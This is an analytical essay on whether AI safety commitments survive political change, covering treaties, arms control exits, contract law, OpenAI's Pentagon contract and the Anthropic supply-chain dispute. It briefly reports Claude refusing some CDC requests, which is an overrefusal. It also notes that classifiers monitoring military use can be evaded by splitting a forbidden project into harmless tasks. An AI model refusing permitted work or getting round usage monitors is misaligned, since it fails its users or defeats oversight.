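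Withdrawals from international organisations are rare as well. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no recent increase. Governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. Many threats are attempts to bargain. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for mail between countries, but stayed after winning lower costs for the country. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members or they were losing power relative to them. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave.

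About half of the states that left came back later, often after a change in domestic politics. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Political turnover can therefore restore a treaty commitment as well as end it, though any model weights released while a state was outside the treaty would stay public.

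The United States may also be less reliable than the average state. The *ExitUS Dataset* contains more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the country withdrew support from an agreement or organisation. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to. In January 2026 the government announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented, but point out that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to.

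### Whether Senate approval makes an agreement last

American presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They may rely on an ordinary statute, their own constitutional powers or a purely political promise, such as Obama's 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If Senate approval makes an agreement last longer, finding 67 votes for an AI agreement might be worth the extra effort.

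In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko compared how long Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements lasted, using American agreements from 1982 to 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's published list of agreements in force. Treaties lasted longer, even after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and divided government. Nyarko concluded that a treaty is a stronger form of commitment.

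Koremenos (2019) objected in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko had left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements arranged sales of surplus American crops to poorer countries. The United States made four of these with Taiwan by 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time, and the cooperation continued even though each agreement ended.

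An example shows how this could produce Nyarko's result. Suppose the United States makes 100 executive agreements and 100 treaties, and every government keeps its promises. Eighty of the executive agreements and 20 of the treaties expire after five years, and the parties sign replacements. If we count those that expired as failures, executive agreements seem to fail four times as often as treaties.

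Koremenos found evidence of this kind of selection in a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date and to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably. But Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis controlling for intended duration, so the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement may still account for part of the difference in durability.

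Political support could also bias the comparison, as it does the one between statutes and executive orders, because fewer later presidents will want to end an agreement that can win 67 senators' votes.

Koremenos also argues that a short agreement can be more serious than a permanent one. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while many African producers expected to grow and wanted a flexible arrangement. The time limit made agreement possible because neither side had to settle the shares for good. The members renegotiated the shares several times, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. A permanent treaty may last only because it requires very little. AI capabilities change at least as fast as the coffee market, so a series of short agreements might suit them better than a permanent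 text. But a hostile successor government can end a short agreement by declining to renew it.

### Four arms control exits

Arms control is the closest precedent for a treaty on dangerous AI, because rivals agree to limit a technology that each fears the other will use.

#### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. If both remained exposed to retaliation, neither would gain by striking first. From 1974 each side could have one site with up to 100 interceptors.

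George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on building a national missile defence, and on 13 December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and did not accuse Russia of cheating. The threat was partly new, but Clinton had faced much the same one and left the decision on deployment to the next president, so the change of president seems to have been the main cause of the withdrawal.

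The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear missiles that had never entered into force. Russia still agreed to a new treaty that reduced deployed warheads. By 2017 the United States had installed 44 long-range interceptors, well below the ABM Treaty's limit of 100. They nevertheless formed a national defence, which the treaty had prohibited. Cost and technical difficulty probably explain the low number better than respect for the treaty does. The United States kept its policy of defending the country only against small attacks until January 2025, when Trump ordered a shield against Russian and Chinese missiles as well.

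#### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it kept the United States in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave, and it left in August 2019.

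The official reason for withdrawing was the accusation of cheating, which America's NATO allies supported. China's growing arsenal also contributed, since China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type. Two presidents faced the same violation and only one withdrew, so the change of president also affected the response.

The United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days after the treaty ended. The notice period had given it time to prepare, so other countries gained almost no time to respond. An AI treaty with six months' notice could have the same flaw if a government could train a forbidden model during those months and deploy it the day after it withdrew.

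Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. Russia abandoned the promise in August 2025, after the United States had sent a launcher to the Philippines. But the treaty's largest effect outlasted it, an example of outcome immutability, because neither side could quickly replace the missiles it had destroyed.

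#### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Its term was ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five. Trump did not agree to an extension before leaving office in January 2021. Biden agreed to the full five years two days before the treaty was due to expire, so the change of government kept it in force. Because no further extension was allowed, the treaty would end in February 2026 whoever was president.

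Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but had no way to make Russia accept inspectors. Russia still promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and said the United States had made a similar promise, BusinessDay reported. The main limits therefore stayed in place for three years without the inspections that had let each side check them.

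In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe New START's limits for another year. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered. It wanted a new treaty that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

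Russia's foreign ministry said that neither party had any further obligations under the treaty. A week later, Liang reports, the foreign minister told parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. Meanwhile, an American official said the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president ordered it.

Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Reagan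 and Gorbachev had made the same statement about nuclear war 41 years earlier (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

#### The landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the convention and was using mines widely in Ukraine.

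A changed threat best explains the withdrawals. Both government and opposition parties supported them. Finland's parliament voted to withdraw by 157 to 18 and Lithuania's by 107 to none. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

Ukraine could not use the same route because the convention does not let a state at war leave until the war is over. The drafters wrote that rule for this situation, but it did not stop Ukraine from announcing in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension.

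Some restraint continued after the withdrawals. All five departing states remained parties to an older agreement that regulates how armed forces use mines, and about 160 states stayed in the convention. Finland had destroyed around a million mines after joining in 2012, so it had to buy or make new ones.

| Treaty | How it ended | Main cause | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | US withdrawal, 2002 | Turnover | Few long-range interceptors; a policy of limited defence until 2025 |
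| INF | US withdrawal, 2019 | Accusation of cheating, with turnover affecting the response | Destroyed missiles stayed destroyed; a disputed Russian moratorium until 2025 |
| New START | Expiry, 2026 | Fixed end date and no agreement on a replacement | A conditional Russian promise to keep to the limits, without inspections |
| Landmine convention | Five withdrawals, effective 2025–26 | Changed threat | The convention among the other members; older rules on mine use |

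The table covers four prominent failures and leaves out treaties that survived a hostile government, so it cannot show how often arms control treaties fail. The four cases do suggest that counting elections would be a poor way to predict when an AI treaty will end. The government that signed the treaty could itself turn against it because of a rival's secret project or a sudden advance by a country outside the treaty.

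### International AI agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not cover national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. Each party may also choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority. A government could therefore comply without requiring powerful models to be tested for dangers.

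The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By the summer of 2025, nearly a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. A party may withdraw at any time without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month period that starts when the notice is received, so a notice received on 10 January would end the party's duties on 1 May.

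The United States would not need to give even that much notice, because it has only signed the convention and is not a party to it. Biden's government signed four months before leaving office, and Trump's could abandon the convention by never sending it to the Senate. A president can also formally disown a signature, as George W. Bush did with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The European Union's AI Act would remain in force even if the union left the convention, so the statute gives Europeans more protection than the treaty does.

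The United States and China have made only informal promises on AI. In November 2024, two months before leaving office, Biden agreed with Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded the agreement in its own summary of the meeting, but they signed no joint text. Neither summary specified what human control required or how either country could check the other's compliance.

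In September 2026 the Trump administration announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

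A later president could drop these understandings without giving notice or even announcing a change of policy. Russia's promise to keep to the New START limits is also informal, but it refers to published numbers, and American satellites can count at least the missile silos and submarines. Neither country can see whether an officer in the other's command centre is deciding or merely approving a computer's recommendation, so if one broke its promise on human control, the other might not find out until a crisis.

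## Court rulings and disputes over contracts with governments

A company with a signed contract can sue if the government breaks it, which nobody can do over an informal understanding between presidents. But American courts seldom make the government keep its promise. A company that proves a breach usually gets money instead, and it may get very little if what the government broke was a safety limit.

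### What a contract secures

The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, generally awards money and cannot order an agency to carry out a contract. Most federal contracts also let the government end them for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work already done, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but does not pay the profit the company expected from the rest.

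The prospect of paying damages can still make a promise credible. In the earlier example of the testing laboratory, cutting the fee gained the government $20 million and cost the firm $125 million. A government that expected to pay for the firm's loss would not cut the fee. If it thought the firm had only a one in ten chance of winning in court, it would expect to pay $12.5 million, less than it gained, and would cut the fee.

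Damages protect safety limits less well, because courts measure damages by what the other party lost. Suppose an agency agrees to pay a developer $100 million a year for two years to use a model, and promises not to use it for mass surveillance. Providing the service costs the developer $80 million a year. The table shows three ways the agency could go back on the deal at the start of the second year.

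| What the agency does | Developer's financial loss | What the developer can usually recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the contract under a convenience clause | $20 million | Little or nothing |
| Ends the contract without any right to do so | $20 million | $20 million |
| Keeps paying, but uses the model for surveillance | None | A token sum |

Breaking a contractual promise meant to prevent surveillance costs an agency almost nothing, and the people it watches are not parties to the contract. The developer and the agency could agree in advance on a payment for each breach, but American courts will not enforce a payment that amounts to a penalty. The developer's main remedy is to stop the service, but it must first find out about the breach and then be able to cut the agency off.

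### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1867 Mississippi's legislature gave a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery in return for $5,000 and yearly payments. A constitutional convention, the first that Black men had helped to elect, then wrote a new state constitution that banned lotteries. When the state moved to close the business, the company argued that its charter was a contract and that the federal Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

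The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), and the lottery company lost its business without compensation. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," wrote Chief Justice Morrison Waite. The Court reasoned that each legislature holds the power to protect the public only for a time and must pass it on intact, so anyone who accepts a lottery charter should know that a later government may withdraw it.

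The same rule can help supporters of AI safety. If a state promised a developer 25 years without mandatory testing, a later legislature could probably require tests anyway.

*Louisville and Nashville v. Mottley* (1911) concerned a contract between private parties. A railway collision injured Erasmus and Annie Mottley in 1871, and they dropped their claims in return for free travel for life. In 1906 Congress banned most free passes, and the railway stopped renewing theirs. The Mottleys asked the courts to make the railway keep its promise. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) summarises Justice John Marshall Harlan's answer that a court cannot enforce a contract that later legislation has made illegal, "even though valid when made". Otherwise people could escape a future law by signing contracts before Congress passed it. The court left open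 whether the Mottleys could recover something for the claims they had given up.

By this reasoning, a developer's contract with a cloud company could not preserve a safety check that Congress later prohibited. But if Congress only repealed a law requiring the check, the two companies could continue it.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows when the government has to pay. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings institutions, known as thrifts, to take over failing ones, which owed more than they owned. Regulators agreed that a buyer could count the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over many years. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this treatment, and three thrifts that had relied on it fell short of the required capital. Regulators seized two of them, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money.

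Seven justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts, but no five agreed on the reasons. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices on most points, held that the regulators had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, not to keep the law the same. Paying damages would leave Congress free to legislate, so Souter saw no need to apply the rule that a government gives up sovereign power only in unmistakable terms.

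Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, thought the rule did apply, because "Governments do not ordinarily agree to curtail their sovereign or legislative powers". But he found the promise clear enough, because the favourable accounting was the reason for the deals and a promise the government could withdraw at will would have been worthless. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented.

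This disagreement affects how a developer should write a contract. Souter's reasoning could protect a developer whenever the government has agreed to bear the cost of a change in the law. Under Scalia's, a safety term in a long purchasing contract might fail because it is not the point of the deal. A developer that wants compensation would be wise to have the government promise explicitly to pay it.

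Glendale waited 15 years after Congress changed the law for an award that held up on appeal. A trial judge awarded it about $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court threw out that figure and in 2004 upheld a smaller award of about $381 million.

### The sovereign acts doctrine

The US government's laws can interfere with its own contracts. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not owe damages when a public and general act obstructs one of those contracts. This puts it in the same position as a private buyer, who would not be liable for the effects of a law passed by Congress.

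In *Conner Bros. Construction v. Geren* (2008), for example, an army commander shut a builder out of a base in Georgia for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while troops there prepared to deploy. The builder lost its claim for the cost of the delay because the closure was a military measure and was not aimed at its contract. Howard and Versweyveld note that the appeals court called the sovereign acts doctrine "inherent in every government contract".

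The government also raised this defence in *Winstar*. Souter rejected it, partly because the 1989 law was largely aimed at the government's own promises to thrifts, although only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. A successor who wants to escape an AI contract without paying therefore has a reason to legislate broadly. Courts would be more likely to accept a law that set new terms for every supplier of military software than one that released the military from a single developer's terms, which would look self-interested.

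### Clauses that freeze the law

Investors who distrust a government sometimes ask for a stabilization clause, also called a freezing clause, under which only the laws in force at signing apply to the contract. Most of these clauses are in investment agreements between foreign companies and states. Howard and Versweyveld asked experts on American government purchasing, who did not recall seeing one.

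Libya's oil concessions had a clause of this kind, which barred the state from changing the companies' rights without their consent. Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969, and his government nationalised two American companies' concessions in 1973 and 1974. In 1977 an international arbitrator ruled that Libya had to restore the companies' rights. Libya never did, but it settled by giving them $152 million worth of crude oil. The clause still gave the companies a claim to compensation after the change of regime, although they lost their concessions.

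A clause in an American government contract could not stop Congress from changing the law either. At most, it could determine who pays for the change. Souter wrote in *Winstar* that a contract of this sort "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty".

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

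OpenAI's published contract language is looser. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to let it independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires thorough testing before deployment.

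OpenAI argues that the contract's references to laws and policies lock in present standards "even if those laws or policies change in the future". Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that the company meant the law "at the time the contract is signed".

Howard and Versweyveld think the words do not achieve this. "Lawful" normally means lawful at the time somebody acts, as both *Mottley* and *Winstar* assumed. The contracts in *Winstar* required the thrifts to comply with all applicable laws, which meant new laws as well as old ones. The weapons clause applies only where some other rule requires human control, so it loses its effect if that rule is removed. In their view, the sentence about the 2023 directive describes it without making it a contractual duty.

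The date on the directive is OpenAI's best evidence that the contract fixes that version, since there was little reason to include a date if any later version would do. But fixing the version would only preserve a duty to test weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that the directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. The department, which is a party to the contract, could therefore give weapons more autonomy by reinterpreting the directive without changing its text, about as easily as a president can revoke an executive order.

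Howard and Versweyveld go further and doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would bind the government. Their cases do not rule out a better option for OpenAI. The Mottleys lost because Congress had forbidden their passes. If Congress or the department merely permitted more autonomous weapons, OpenAI could still sell a service that excluded them. It could have copied the 2023 standard into the contract as a term of its own, or written a flat ban. A court would then not need to decide which version of the law applied. The remedy for a breach would still be weak, but the department could not remove the limit by rewriting its own policy.

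An amendment to OpenAI's contract with the US Defense Department, announced on 2 March 2026, bars the department from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Astral Codex Ten notes that the government may lawfully buy most such data and analyse it in bulk, so this term goes beyond existing law. OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

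The amendment still has gaps. It opens with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room for the same argument over which laws apply. Because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover data on Americans that an agency collects incidentally while monitoring foreigners. The announced changes did not alter the weapons clause. OpenAI has published only extracts, so the full contract may contain stronger terms.

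### OpenAI's technical safeguards

In addition to the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on safeguards it controls itself. It deploys its models only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers to check how the department uses them, and assigns security-cleared engineers and safety researchers to the work. These measures do not depend on what "lawful" means, so they could hold even if Howard and Versweyveld are right about the contract.

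Cloud deployment keeps the models off drones and other equipment in the field. It also makes it harder for the department to get a copy that it could retrain. OpenAI claims that cloud deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, which it believes would need a model on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because a model in the cloud could steer a weapon from a distance, as a human pilot steers a drone. An enemy might jam the connection, which would make such a weapon less useful in some battles but would not prevent the department from building it.

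The classifiers could do more, because they can refuse a request at once, while a lawsuit over it might take years. OpenAI says it can update them and has full control of its safeguards, but it has published no contract term that lets a classifier block a lawful request. Without such a term, the department could call every refusal of a lawful task a breach. If the term exists, it matters more than any promise OpenAI has quoted, and Astral Codex Ten finds it strange that the company has not emphasized it. Classifiers can also miss a forbidden project if somebody splits it into harmless-looking tasks, such as matching names to addresses.

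Staff with security clearances might notice what the classifiers miss. The lawyer the anonymous authors consulted was very sceptical that the department would give these staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations. The government can also withdraw their clearances.

OpenAI can end the contract if the department violates it, and because it runs the safeguards it might be able to enforce that decision quickly. The department can protect itself by using several suppliers. Escaping OpenAI's limits is then no harder than moving the work to a company without them. In Anthropic's case, the government allowed six months for such a move.

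### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Trump administration awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

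That autumn, although no election had taken place since the agreement, the department changed its position and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, which it was preparing to offer on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

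Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. The threats conflicted, because declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that Claude was dangerous to the military, while using the Act implied that the military could not do without it.

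Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement that day. On the morning of 4 March an under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

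### Two statutes and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
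| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Result | 27 August: Anthropic won on nearly every claim | 25 September: the government won, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war.

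Lin's final ruling in August found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had also failed to give the company a hearing first and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin did not think the department feared sabotage, because it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services and had kept negotiating with the company. The government had also begun discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

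Lin's rulings protected the company from punishment for insisting on the two limits, but neither required the department to buy Claude. Because the department could still choose any supplier, even a complete victory for the company would not have restored the limits to military work.

The ruling also left the second designation in place. On 3 September, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

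The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation three weeks later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had enough evidence of a risk, had given Anthropic prompt notice and had later offered it a fair chance to respond. It also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Lin had concluded that the department did so because of the company's public statements.

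The two courts' rulings conflict partly because one statute refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and an American company fits the first term more easily. The courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from much the same events. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

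Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

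### Technical control as a security risk

The two courts described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the company hands over a finished model and then cannot change it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The two limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, but in court it backed away from this and argued that the company might secretly alter a model before delivery.

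The D.C. Circuit's majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In a 2025 incident discussed in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

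These accounts are compatible because Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude already on a military network, but it trains each new version and so can influence the department's tools for as long as the department keeps buying new versions. The majority treated that influence as a security risk even though Anthropic used it for safety.

A developer may never learn that a customer has broken a limit that exists only in a contract, but if the developer builds the limit into the model, the department can cite it as a reason to exclude the company. The ruling does not order any developer to remove a safeguard, so a safeguard can stay in place while the military uses a rival model without it.

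OpenAI seems more exposed to this argument than Anthropic was, because it can update its classifiers while the department is using its models. The government wrongly claimed that Anthropic had this kind of continuing control. The current department accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but a later secretary who disliked one of OpenAI's limits could call the same control a supply-chain risk. The secretary would have to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

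Exclusion can also cost a company much more than the disputed contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the government's combined measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Much of the risk came from Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors, which Lin ruled illegal. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower, but it still bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what else could count as a supply-chain risk.

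A later secretary could lift the designation, but future secretaries could still rely on the majority's reading of the statute unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changed it.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case applies even if Anthropic intends no harm, because a supplier that can alter or withhold important technology creates a risk for the people relying on it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

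Two episodes gave some support to this worry. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use, but the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

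Limits better than these would still face a democratic objection, because voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. A company that can forbid surveillance could later adopt a worse rule, or drop a good one to win business. If every supplier set its own conditions, the rules of war would depend on which software a military used.

The department denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little at the time. They would have mattered most if this government changed its mind or a later one had other intentions.

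Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the department could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument answers much of the complaint about a veto, since a supplier can veto only the use of its own product, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another one. The argument is less convincing when the department already depends on the product during a conflict.

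The argument from democracy is strongest where elected officials have decided what the military may do. Congress has passed general laws on the use of force, but according to Astral Codex Ten, only the department's own policy deals specifically with autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" therefore leaves much of the decision about autonomous weapons to the department that wants them. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into a statute. The limits would then come from elected officials and apply to every supplier, and the department could not remove them by changing vendors or revising a directive.

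## Case histories of technical locks after politics turned against them

Engineers built rules into cars, reactors and weapons long before anyone did so with AI, and some of those rules later lost the support of people in power. American car safety is a good case for comparing a device with a legal rule because regulators tried both within a decade for the same purpose.

### Seat belts and airbags

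Most American drivers in the early 1970s did not wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had tried reminder buzzers, but people silenced them by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The agency required an ignition interlock in 1974-model cars from 15 August 1973, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). The engine would start only if the driver was seated and had latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting.

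Congress received more letters about the seat-belt interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In late October 1974, 14 months after the interlock requirement began, President Ford signed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which banned the requirement. Ford's *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) presented the act as a renewed commitment to road safety, and other parts of the act did tighten the rules.

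Removing the lock required almost nothing of the government. Manufacturers stopped fitting it, and owners of existing cars could have it disconnected. When Senator Thomas Eagleton asked whether any regulation prohibited this, NHTSA replied that its rules covered only factory installation.

The ban on mandatory interlocks has lasted much longer than the interlocks did. The US Code (2009) still barred safety standards from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply, and it limited any compulsory buzzer to eight seconds. Congress relaxed this in 2012, but NHTSA still cannot require an interlock. Drivers may now accept more than the law allows regulators to require. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes an insurance institute's study in which about 80 per cent of participants accepted a lock on the gearshift, though only 32 per cent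 favoured one on the ignition. People who push an unpopular safeguard therefore risk both losing it and having the legislature forbid regulators to try anything similar.

NHTSA also worked on passive restraints, which were airbags or automatic belts that protected occupants without any action on their part. In 1977 President Carter's transportation secretary required them in all new cars by the 1984 model year, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The Reagan administration delayed the rule soon after taking office and rescinded it in October 1981. It argued that manufacturers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives.

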